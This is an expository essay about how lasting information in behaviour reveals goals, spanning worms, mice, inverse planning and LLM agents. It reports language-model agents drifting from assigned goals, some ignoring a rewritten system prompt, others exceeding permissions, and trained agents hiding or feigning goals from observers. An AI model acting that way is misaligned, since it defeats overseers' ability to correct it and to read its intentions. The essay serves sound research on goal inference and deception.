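*Fluctuating landscapes and heavy tails in animal behavior* (Costa, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on worms that has no equivalent in flies so far. Twelve roundworms crawled freely for 35 minutes, alternating between fairly straight runs and reorientations called pirouettes. A model with fixed transition probabilities matched the correlations in their behaviour over about 10 seconds, but not over longer times. Worms taken off their food gradually make fewer pirouettes, so they search farther away. When Costa and colleagues let the model's parameters change over time in the same way, it also reproduced the long-range correlations.

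A behaviour with a constant chance of ending has exponentially distributed durations, but a mixture of many different chances produces a much longer tail. If the chances vary widely enough, the probability of a duration t falls as t^(−2), as researchers have reported in animals from sharks to rats. When Costa and colleagues tested a mutant worm in which the slow adaptation is suppressed, the heavy tails disappeared.

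This is good evidence that slow adaptation causes the slow decay. It is less clearly evidence of a goal. If the worms' goal was to find food, they all had that goal throughout, so it could not have contributed any measurable information. The time each worm had been without food did vary, and a record of that time is a memory. The persistent information is therefore about the past, although the worm may well use it to pursue its goal.

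Takahashi and El Hady describe a system with no goals. It follows one behaviour until it meets a constraint, such as a wall, and then picks another at random, regardless of what came before. Each behaviour's share of the time equals its share of starts multiplied by its average duration, divided by the average duration of all behaviours. In the fly recordings, the dominant behaviour accounted for only 13% of starts but filled 49% of the time. A behaviour can therefore dominate an animal's day because it lasts a long time once it starts. If some durations are extremely long, time averages may never stabilise. A record of such a system "looks optimized, yet nothing has been optimized". Spending a lot of time on one activity is therefore not enough to show that an animal has a goal, though this doesn't show that flies lack goals.

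Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, treat non-Markovian behaviour as merely a sign that the description leaves something out. They cite recent Markov models that, once they include hidden states, accurately describe the behaviour of worms, young zebrafish and mice. The mouse model has five hidden states, with labels such as "grooming", "local investigation" and "social engagement", and its developers found corresponding activity in the prefrontal cortex.

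A label for a cluster of movements is a hypothesis about the animal's goal, even when, like "social engagement", it sounds more like an aim than "active" does. Testing that hypothesis would take an intervention. Experiments with trained animals don't necessarily help, because they often hold the goal constant. In a task that Mazzucato describes, for example, rats wait at a port to earn a larger drink of water. The experimenters know the goal, but it is the same on every trial.

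### Language-model agents with assigned goals

It is much easier to give different goals to a language model, because the experimenter can state each goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the run. Software turns the model into an agent by letting it use tools repeatedly. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used this method to study goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time.

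The agents managed a simulated share portfolio. Some had to maximise profit and others had to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, and no stock served both goals. For 30 simulated quarters, each agent received news stories and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but none contained an order to change. The main drift score was the share of the budget that an agent put into suitable stocks in a run without pressure, minus the share in a run with pressure. For example, shares of 80% and 60% gave a score of 0.2.

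Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per condition. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of seeking profit, which filled more than 90,000 tokens. However, it sometimes failed to sell a few of the wrong stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

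The amount of text since the instructions does not seem to explain most of the drift from the goal. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were imitating the behaviour they saw in their own record. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

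In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure, all the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a long run with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. In a simulated emergency room, where agents decided which patients to treat first, the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

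Menon and colleagues also replaced the goal partway through a run, a control that distinguishes a current goal from the traces of an old one. After the agent had spent 15 steps seeking profit, they rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, although the version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched. The original instruction was no longer in the prompt, so the old goal must have reached the agent through the record of its earlier behaviour or through the messages now urging it to make money.

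Other recent experiments use words like "drift" and "persistence" for different things:

- *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives programming agents a constraint that may conflict with values they learned in training. It identifies three likely causes of violations, namely the agent's values, outside pressure and the amount of accumulated context.
- Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested whether agents keep working until they have collected a required number of valid items. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many tasks that asked for 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition when the target was 100.
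- *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 13 models and 25,207 runs, and measures whether agents stay within their permissions. The most capable models exceeded them at rates between 0.43 and 0.61. Most of the violations came from collecting too much data early on, so they don't show a goal that fades with time.

An agent that stops at 60 items may have lost track of its goal, or it may have miscounted. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues more generally that failure can reflect limited ability as well as a missing goal. Its agent, GPT-OSS-20B, chose the best moves less often in larger and more cluttered grids, even though its instructions were the same. In grids with a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key, so an observer could easily have mistaken collecting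 keys for one of its goals.

### What adherence scores imply about information

An agent can score highly on adherence to an assigned goal even if its behaviour carries no information about that goal. For example, an agent that always seeks profit, whatever its instructions, scores perfectly when profit is the assigned goal. Behaviour can carry information about the goal only if the goal varies, so suppose a coin toss assigns either profit or low emissions, and an observer classifies the agent's later behaviour as serving one or the other. The adherence rates for the two goals then determine how much information the classification carries about the assigned goal.

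| Adherence when told to seek profit | Adherence when told to cut emissions | Information about the goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.71 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.12 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 |

The second and third rows have the same average adherence, but one carries twice as much information as the other. The agent in the last row always does the opposite of what it was told.

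Arike and colleagues tested both goals under pressure, so their recordings could support such a calculation. But their published scores can't be put directly into the table, because they are averages of budget shares rather than the proportion of runs in which the agent followed each goal. The scoring rule also sets any result better than the baseline to zero. Each step's score includes all earlier purchases, so it doesn't show what the agent's behaviour reveals at that step.

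Menon and colleagues use the current portfolio instead, which lets an agent recover from earlier mistakes. But shares stay in a portfolio until someone sells them, so old holdings can reflect a goal that no longer guides the agent, and new purchases are better evidence of its current goal.

The models that ignored the rewritten prompt show that behaviour can keep reflecting an earlier goal even when an agent fails to follow its current instructions. Their behaviour stayed consistent with the first goal for ten steps after it was removed from the prompt. If the experiment were repeated with the first goal chosen by coin toss, and the models stuck to whichever goal they received, their late behaviour would carry a full bit of information about the old goal, which they were no longer supposed to pursue, and none about an independently chosen new one.

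In most of the other trading runs, the instructions stayed in the prompt, so the agent could re-read its goal. To get a decay curve comparable to those for flies, an experimenter could assign goals at random, remove the instructions after a few steps, and measure how well the goal can be inferred from purchases as time passes. The agent could still infer its goal from the record of earlier purchases, so a further version of the experiment would have to remove that record too.

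*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given the current state. This reflects the agent's influence on its surroundings rather than its goal.

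## How does persistence help an observer infer a goal?

An observer can try to infer an agent's goal from its actions. A single action is usually weak evidence because it would make sense under several goals. But if the goal persists, every later action is evidence about the same goal, and the observer can combine the evidence.

To do this, the observer needs a model of how the agent would act under each possible goal. Bayes' rule then works backwards from actions to goals:

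P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last factor is the probability the observer gave to the goal before seeing any actions. This method is called inverse planning, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another. Their model agent usually takes the best action for its goal g, but sometimes makes mistakes:

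P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β C_g(s, a))

Here C_g(s, a) is the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes action a in state s, and β measures how reliable the agent is. If β is 2, an action that makes the journey one unit longer is 7.4 times less likely than the best action. If β is 0.5, it is only 1.6 times less likely, so each action is weaker evidence of the goal.

### Adding up the evidence

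The logarithm of the odds is easiest to work with, because independent pieces of evidence add. The two-site agent spends 90% of its time at its preferred site, so each sighting at A multiplies the odds that it prefers A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. This adds 3.17 bits to the log-odds, and a sighting at B subtracts the same amount. If the agent does prefer A, nine sightings in ten are at A on average, so the average gain is (0.9 − 0.1) × 3.17 = 2.5 bits per sighting.

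An observer needs odds of 99 to 1, or 6.6 bits, to be 99% confident. Two sightings at A give odds of 81 to 1, just short of this, and three give 729 to 1. The first three sightings all agree in 73% of runs. An observer who keeps looking until one site leads by three needs 3.7 sightings on average.

These bits measure log-odds, which can grow without limit as the remaining doubt shrinks towards zero, whereas mutual information can't exceed the goal's 1 bit of entropy.

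The calculation also assumes that the sightings are far enough apart to be nearly independent. Three consecutive steps at B give odds of only 27 to 1 in favour of B. Someone who treated them as independent would calculate odds of 729 to 1 and be wrong far more often than they expected.

The observer can then forecast what the agent will do by averaging over the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. After one sighting at A, the chance of finding the agent there at a time far in the future is 82%. After three sightings, it is 89.9%. No further evidence can raise it above 90%, because the remaining uncertainty is about details that the agent's past doesn't determine.

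### When the goal can change

If the goal can change, old evidence may concern a goal the agent no longer has. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the best way to handle this when there are two possibilities and a constant chance H of a switch before each observation. If L is the log-odds after the last observation (using natural logarithms), the log-odds before the next one are

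ψ = L + log[(1 − H)/H + e^(−L)] − log[(1 − H)/H + e^L]

The observer then adds the new evidence to ψ. As H approaches zero, ψ approaches L, and the observer keeps all the old evidence. If H is 0.5, ψ is zero and the old evidence has no effect. For values of H in between, weak beliefs are multiplied by about 1 − 2H at each step, and strong beliefs are capped at log[(1 − H)/H].

If the goal has a 1% chance of switching at each step, the odds an observer gives for the next step's goal can never exceed 99 to 1, however long the record, because even someone who knew the present goal for certain would have to allow for a switch. Forecasts further ahead are less certain. Weak evidence loses 2% of its remaining weight with each step, so it loses half its weight in about 34 steps.

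The rule works well only if the observer assumes the right amount of persistence. Suppose the two-site agent's goal flips with probability 0.01 per step and an observer looks every ten steps. The goal then has about a 9% chance of differing from one look to the next. The observer finds the agent at A ten times in a row and then at B twice. The table shows how strongly observers with different assumptions about persistence would believe the current goal is A.

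| Assumed chance of a different goal at the next look | After ten looks at A | After one look at B | After two looks at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |
| 9% (correct) | 98.8% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The observer in the first row assumes too much persistence and would need ten looks at B just to return to even odds. Ten looks take 100 steps, the average time between flips, so the goal may well have changed back by then. The observer in the last row assumes too little persistence, so every stray visit to the other site reverses its opinion, and that opinion is wrong 10% of the time.

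People can learn roughly how much persistence to assume. In one of the experiments by Glaze and colleagues, people saw a star on a screen and chose which of two triangles it had come from. The probability that the source would switch was fixed within each block of trials but ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across blocks, and nobody told the participants what it was. The switching rates implied by their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with the true rates. Piet, El Hady and Brody (2018), in *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment*, found that rats discounted old evidence at the best possible rate, given the noise in their own senses. Making the environment more or less changeable also changed how quickly the rats discounted evidence. These tasks involve a hidden source that persists and switches as a goal does, but they don't show that people or rats reason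 about goals in this way.

### How people judge the goals of a moving dot

Baker and colleagues tested goal inference directly with animations of a dot, described to viewers as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations with three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point along it. In the third, 23 people saw between one and four paths by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

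The researchers compared these judgements with four models. One assumed a fixed goal, one allowed the goal to change after any move, one allowed a subgoal on the way to a fixed goal, and one used only the most recent move. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human judgement.

| Model | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
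| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the model that used only the last move did almost as well as the best model, because most of the animations didn't distinguish between the two models. The evidence that people accumulate information comes mainly from a few trials in which the latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well. The gap in the wall was the shorter way to B, so if the dot had earlier gone around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The last-move model gave A and B almost equal ratings. When the dot then stepped clearly towards B, people changed their minds at once, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

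The fixed-goal model could explain a change of direction only as a mistake, so it fitted people's judgements best when it assumed an unreliable agent (β = 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model). Assuming too much persistence therefore also made every other move weaker evidence of the agent's goal.

Baker and colleagues conclude that people expect goals to persist but occasionally change. However, the best-fitting chance of a change was 0.25 per move in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, which implies that people expected a goal to last only a few moves. The researchers suggest that asking people about earlier goals in the second experiment may have encouraged them to look for changes.

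The third experiment involved persistence across separate journeys. Someone who makes a detour on the way home once may have changed their mind, but if they pass through the same spot from several different starting points, they probably meant to go there. People inferred a subgoal more readily when the detour was longer and when more of the paths shared it. The changing-goal model failed because it treated each detour as an arbitrary change of mind and so predicted more such changes in future.

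No single model best matched people's judgements in all three experiments, but in each one, the model that matched them best also gave the dots' movements the highest probability. People may therefore use the behaviour they see to infer both the kind of goal and the particular goal.

Researchers still add up evidence in this way. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) does so step by step for each hypothesis about an agent's goals and beliefs, but uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be under that hypothesis.

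### Rewards that switch

Inverse planning usually selects a goal from a short list. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates a reward function, which gives each state or action a number according to how much the agent values it. Early methods fitted one reward function to the whole record of behaviour, which poorly describes a mouse that looks for water, drinks and then goes home.

Several newer methods let the reward change over time. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (2022) lets it drift smoothly, while *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) lets it switch between a few alternatives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lets the chance of a switch depend on where the animal is, and the reward depend on where it has just been.

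They applied the method to ten thirsty mice that had roamed a maze with 127 locations for seven hours in the dark. One port gave water, at most once every 90 seconds. The three reward functions that fitted best corresponded to seeking water, returning to the entrance and exploring, although the algorithm had no information about the location of the port or the entrance. In the exploring mode, the inferred reward for a mouse at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense given the wait for more water. Simpler versions of the method switched rapidly between modes, and in some of the segments they classified as water-seeking, the mouse never reached the port.

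The method was less convincing for mice in an empty arena, where letting the reward depend on the previous movement made predictions worse. Ke and colleagues attribute this to merging repeated movements when they prepared the data, which distorted time. They also compared the five inferred rewards with levels of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward, and found correlations from 0.04 to 0.48. These correlations provide some independent support for two of the rewards and little for the rest.

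A constant chance of switching goals is also often unrealistic, since a mouse is more likely to stop looking for water once it has drunk. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network that reads the record so far and estimates which of several goals the agent has at each step. They tested it on a simulated agent that became more likely to give up each time it met a barrier. The estimates tracked this hidden frustration and changed sharply after repeated encounters with barriers.

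On the maze recordings, their method recovered the same three goals as Ke and colleagues' method and scored better on data it was not trained on. The difference is roughly equivalent to giving a mouse's actual move a probability of 52% instead of 48%. But the network uses the current action as well as earlier ones to assign a goal, so the score may overstate how well the method would predict a move in advance.

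Sheng and colleagues also ran the method on recordings of robot arms and found four phases, which they call approach, grasp, carry and idle. They take this as a sign that artificial agents switch between distinct goals. However, people were controlling the robots remotely, so any goals were presumably the operators'.

These methods can also build persistence into their results. For the maze, Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid changes of goal during training. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the explanation with the fewest changes of reward, because a reward that may change at any time can be ambiguous at every step. These assumptions are reasonable for finding out what an animal wants, but if a method favours long-lasting goals, the fact that it finds them is not independent evidence that the animal's goals last. Ke and colleagues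 instead use the data to estimate how likely the animal is to switch goals, so their segments are somewhat better evidence of persistence.

### What a longer record cannot fix

A longer record doesn't help an observer distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour, such as reaching site A and reaching the warmer site when A is always warmer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which reward functions an observer can't distinguish under the standard models of behaviour, even if they know the agent's policy perfectly.

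Someone who only wants to copy the agent in the same surroundings can ignore this ambiguity, but if the surroundings change, the agent may follow the warmth to site B. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming that the agent acts on an internal model of the world.

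Watching an agent in different environments helps an observer infer its goal. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then choose the ones that should reduce their uncertainty most. This significantly reduced the number of demonstrations they needed.

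A mistaken model of how the agent plans is harder to correct, and persistence can make the error worse. Suppose a commuter goes home past a bakery every evening because she wrongly believes the direct road is closed. An observer expects this detour on 90% of evenings if she wants bread and on 10% if she only wants to get home. After five evenings, the observer's odds are 59,049 to 1 in favour of bread, because the observer has treated one lasting false belief as five independent, unlikely mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes the same point about people's systematic biases, which mislead any method that treats them as random noise.

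They also prove a more general result about planners, where a planner p is a process that turns a reward R into a policy p(R). For any observed policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The two-site agent may want to be at A, or it may want to be at B and reliably fail to get there. Watching it in more environments may not settle the question, because a planner that always does the opposite of what is best fits its behaviour equally well in every environment.

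Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such explanations either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the program. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that the agent wants nothing and just happens to follow this policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to assume something about how rational the agent is or what it is likely to want, and cannot get this assumption from behaviour alone.

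People make such assumptions all the time and often agree about them. The assumptions don't have to be perfect. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Still, a persistent pattern can make an observer very sure of what an agent will keep doing without showing that the agent wants the result.

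### Agents that hide their goals

An agent can also deliberately keep evidence of its goal from accumulating. In an early example, Strouse and colleagues trained their agent Alice to hide her goal from an observer, Bob. In one of their games, the goal was in either the top left or the top right corner of a small grid. Alice learned to go straight up and turn only when she had to. Hiding the goal did not lengthen her route, but Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal than when Alice had learned to share it.

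While Alice goes up, each move is equally likely under both goals and adds nothing to the log-odds, so Bob learns nothing about her goal however many of these moves he sees. She reveals it as soon as she turns. Hiding her goal this way only delays the evidence, unless Alice is willing to give something up. In a second game, each door needed its own key, and a master key that opened both doors was further away. In about half of the training runs, Alice learned to take the longer route to the master key to keep her goal secret. Bob then reached the door first, or at the same time, in far fewer than half of the games, compared with nearly every game when Alice didn't hide her goal.

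Later work distinguishes between keeping an observer uncertain and making the observer believe something false. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) calls a policy equivocal if the real goal and a chosen false one seem equally likely to the observer, targeted if the observer infers a particular false goal, and diversionary if the observer is wrong in any way. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2025), imitating a false goal often reduces the agent's short-term reward, but has stronger and more lasting effects than ambiguity.

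How long a pretence misleads an observer depends partly on how much persistence the observer assumes. Suppose the two-site agent prefers A but pretends to prefer B for three well-spaced sightings. An observer who thinks goals never change then has odds of 729 to 1 in favour of B, and needs three honest sightings to return to even odds. An observer who allows a 9% chance of change between sightings returns to even odds after one honest sighting and is 90% sure of A after two, but wrongly concludes that the agent used to prefer B.

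Repeated deception can also reveal an agent's goal. If an agent always feints towards B before going to A, and towards A before going to B, an observer who has noticed the pattern can infer the destination from the feint as easily as from an honest move. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this harder problem in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, where an agent has to hide its destination from an observer who learns from one encounter to the next.

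## Is slowly decaying information enough to show a goal, and is it required?

Inverse planning assumes that the observed thing has a goal and infers only which one. Without that assumption, lasting information is much weaker evidence. A gravestone, for example, has no goal but shows the same name to two visitors a century apart. If the mason was equally likely to carve any of a thousand names, their readings share about 10 bits, far more than the two-site agent could ever supply. Lasting information is not required either, since some agents that clearly have goals leave none in their visible behaviour.

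### Lasting information without a goal

The letters on a gravestone last because little acts on them, and nothing repairs them if frost chips one away. The stone also does nothing, so its behaviour can't favour one outcome over another. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a maze with cheese in it and a stone in place of the usual mouse. Since the stone can't move, it would behave the same whether or not it craved cheese. They are criticising a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well someone could predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a given outcome. The measure gives zero to any system that can't affect the outcome, which seems right for a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard object, in the similar case of a mouse in a maze without cheese, that zero is then the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts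 as equally goal-directed. But behaviours can be equally goal-directed because none of them is goal-directed at all.

A gas in a sealed, insulated flask keeps its total energy. If someone fills many such flasks at different temperatures, the flasks can still be told apart by temperature years later. If someone then warms one flask with a match, it stays warmer for good, because the added energy is conserved too. A room with a thermostat would lose the extra heat and return to its set temperature, but nothing in the flask corrects the change.

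A river's path depends on the slope under the water at each point, not on where the path leads. The river still returns to its bed after flowing around a boulder, and rain from anywhere in the basin ends up at the same river mouth. A thousand-year-old map of the valley might still predict the water's path. But a trickle that runs into a hollow stays there, even if climbing a few centimetres would take it to the sea. A dog, by contrast, will move away from its food to get around a fence.

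If the dog has a limp, that also survives disturbance. After being knocked off balance, the dog soon limps as before, wherever it is going. But the limp involves no outcome that the dog adjusts its behaviour to secure. On rough ground, the dog changes its steps and route to reach the bowl, but not to keep limping.

Habits are harder to exclude, because many began as ways of reaching a goal. A commuter who changed jobs last year may still turn toward the old office every morning. Psychologists test for habits in rats by training them to press a lever for food, then making the food unattractive, for instance by letting them eat their fill of it before the test. Rats that press to get the food now press less, but after long training, rats sometimes press almost as often as before. Their pressing still carries information about what they once wanted, but it depends little on whether they want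 it now.

A wall can make everything near it predictable. If one crosses a yard, every path through the yard bends round it, this year and next, whoever is walking. To separate the walker's contribution from the wall's, we can ask what something moving at random would have done. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, build this comparison into a measure. Let m be the share of moves that bring an animal closer to a supposed goal, and r the share that would do so by chance, given the walls and other constraints. The score is

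(m − r) / (1 − r)

On an open line, half of random moves lead towards the goal, so r is 0.5 and an animal that makes 60% of its moves towards the goal scores 0.2. If walls make 60% of random moves lead that way too, the same animal scores zero. Lee and McShea give the example of a bacterium at the edge of a dish with food in the centre, which tends to move towards the food simply because the edge blocks the other direction. Where every possible move leads towards the goal, the score is undefined, since no behaviour could show that the animal was seeking it. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls into it whichever way it turns.

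Moving surroundings can have the same effect as walls. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, compare two swimmers heading away from a beach. A rip current is carrying one, and the other wants to get away from noisy children. An observer on a cliff might see identical paths, each predictable from one minute to the next. But the current would carry the first swimmer out to sea even if they were struggling back towards the shore.

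Real pursuit can be much harder to detect than a wall. Lee and McShea applied their measure to recordings of *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel with more of an attractive chemical at one end. They checked the direction of movement every half second and found scores of about 0.04 along most of the channel, which means only about 52 moves in 100 went toward the end with more of the chemical. If successive moves were independent, an observer would need about 1,400 moves, or nearly twelve minutes of one bacterium's swimming, to be 99% sure which end that was.

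### Goals without lasting information

Some goals last only seconds. A goalkeeper dives left for one shot and right for the next, and knowing the earlier aim soon doesn't help predict what the goalkeeper will do. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals in general as transient attractors, states towards which an organism's sensing and movement converge for a while. They place these attractors within a web of means and ends that keeps the organism going. On this view, a brief aim can still be a goal.

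A short-lived goal can guide the two-site agent yet leave almost no long-term correlation in its positions. Suppose the goal flips with probability 0.25 per step, so each goal lasts four steps on average. The agent is still at its currently preferred site 77% of the time, and its position shares 0.22 bits of information with its current goal. But positions ten steps apart share less than 0.00001 bits. The goal and the details of movement both lose half their correlation with each step, so there is no lag at which only the goal's correlation remains. An observer could detect the goal only if they already knew it, for instance because they had set it.

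A purely reactive seeker raises a different problem, because the information that persists in its behaviour is stored outside it. A robot with two light sensors, wired to its motors so that it always turns towards the brighter side, can find a lamp from anywhere in the room without any memory. If the lamp could be in any of eight places and stays there, the robot's early and late movements may share as much as 3 bits of information, all of it from the lamp's position. Measuring the signals inside the robot at two moments would not reveal that the robot stores none of this information, because the lamp drives the signals both times. Covering the sensors would reveal it, because the robot would immediately lose the lamp.

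Researchers have run a similar experiment on dung beetles, which roll a ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal it. Many steer by polarised light in the sky. Babcock and McShea report that beetles wearing small head shields that block their view of the sky can't find their way from the pile. They take this as evidence that the guidance comes from outside the animal. But the beetle is probably not purely reactive. Babcock and McShea also mention neurons whose activity corresponds to "celestial snapshots", and a stored picture of the sky would be a memory of the direction the beetle had chosen.

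Something has to last as long as the pursuit does, but it can be the lamp, the sky or fixed wiring rather than a changeable state inside the agent. But people can also spend their lives looking for the Holy Grail, as Lee and McShea recount the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointing out in 1959. A grail that doesn't exist can't send signals to guide them, so the aim has to persist in the seekers themselves, or in their books and companions.

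An agent can also keep a goal without showing it in its behaviour. Suppose a hotel guest takes the same lift and corridor to any of eight rooms, and only the last turn differs. If he remembers his room number, his memory holds 3 bits throughout, but his walk reveals nothing about the room until the last turn. Any two stretches of the walk before that turn share no information about his room. Van Dijk found a less extreme form of this concealment in agents that use as little information about their goals as possible.

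Consider a guest who has forgotten his room number and reads it off his key card at the end of the corridor. His walk is identical, although he didn't remember the number along the way. To tell the two guests apart, the hotel would have to create an earlier point where the goal could affect the route, perhaps by opening a side door that offers a shorter way to some of the rooms. A guest who remembers his number would take the side door if it shortened the way to his room.

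### Scrambling the instructions

The essay about an automaton and its punched tape adds a condition that excludes several of the lasting things above. Information counts as goal-like only if it reaches a distant outcome despite disturbances on the way. In the essay's opening everyday example, someone with a hundred dinner parties to hold writes instructions for a secretary, who must hire an event planner. A typing error in the part about finding the planner usually either makes no difference or prevents the parties altogether. If the error is in the part meant for the planner, the parties go ahead with strange food, and the host can often work out the error from the menu.

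The automaton builds an AI system that broadcasts to Pluto. As a numerical example, suppose someone replaces a 40-bit segment of the tape with random bits. Suppose also that 99.9% of replacements for a construction step stop the project, and the others do no harm. The table shows what a listener near Pluto could learn about the random bits a century later.

| What the segment held | What the listener hears | Information about the new bits | Effect of scrambling the segment again |
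|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant text | The planned broadcast | 0 bits | None |
| A construction step | Almost always silence | 0.01 bits | Almost always silence again |
| The radio pattern | An altered broadcast | 40 bits | A new alteration |

Only the radio pattern is goal-like, because the AI system keeps broadcasting it through storms and earthquakes. According to the essay, changing a construction step might leave a working system that behaves differently, for example by altering how the automaton trains it, but this should be rare. This expectation is an intuition about one imagined workshop. If small changes in training often produced systems with different aims, scrambling the training steps could change the broadcast too, and the distinction between construction and goal would be less clear.

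A simple recording passes half of this test. If a transmitter playing a tape towards Pluto replaced the AI system, any change to the tape would reach Pluto in full. But if a storm turned the dish by a few degrees, the broadcast would miss Pluto from then on. Babcock and McShea make the same point about a beetle, which could in principle leave the dung pile by running through a fixed series of muscle contractions and footfalls, but one knock could send it the wrong way for good. In a century without storms, the recording and the AI system would look the same from Pluto, so the experimenter has to introduce disturbances to tell them apart.

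An error-corrected message passes the whole test without having a goal. Suppose a message travels through ten relay stations, and each copy of a bit has a 10% chance of flipping at each station. If the stations pass on a single copy, only 0.008 bits of information about each original bit arrive. If each station receives nine copies, takes a majority vote and sends out nine fresh ones, 0.93 bits arrive. Any change to the original message therefore reaches the far end almost intact, despite disturbances at every stage.

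Attributing the goal to the network does not answer the objection, because the test picks out the content of the message, not its delivery. Some networks find another route when a cable breaks, which does look like pursuing a goal, but that goal is delivery. The same doubt applies to the broadcast. The AI system's goal might be to send whatever pattern it received. That goal would never vary, so it would carry no measurable information, and the pattern would be only what the system sends in pursuing it.

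A further check, which is not in the essay, is whether changing the segment alters the means as well as the end. Changing the destination on the tape from Pluto to Neptune will make a capable system aim its dish differently, allow for a different orbit and respond differently when a storm moves the dish, whereas changing a few notes of the music will alter almost nothing else. By this standard, the destination is much better evidence of a goal than the music, although the listener can recover both.

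### Persistence and plasticity

Surviving disturbance was a common test of purpose long before anyone measured it with information. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist William McDougall contrasted a billiard ball, which stays where someone puts it, with a guinea pig that runs back to its hole and tries to get round obstacles. Later philosophers divided this idea into persistence and plasticity. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* reports the philosopher Ernest Nagel's definitions of both. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if, within limits, it adjusts its behaviour when something threatens to keep it from its goal.

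This plasticity is unrelated to what Abel and colleagues call plasticity, which is the directed information from observations to actions. Persistence in Nagel's sense also doesn't mean that one part of a trajectory predicts another. Lee and McShea mention a bacterium that swims in a straight line away from its food. Researchers who study random walks would call its movement persistent because each step resembles the last, and its heading would carry information for as long as it kept going. But the bacterium shows no persistence in pursuing food.

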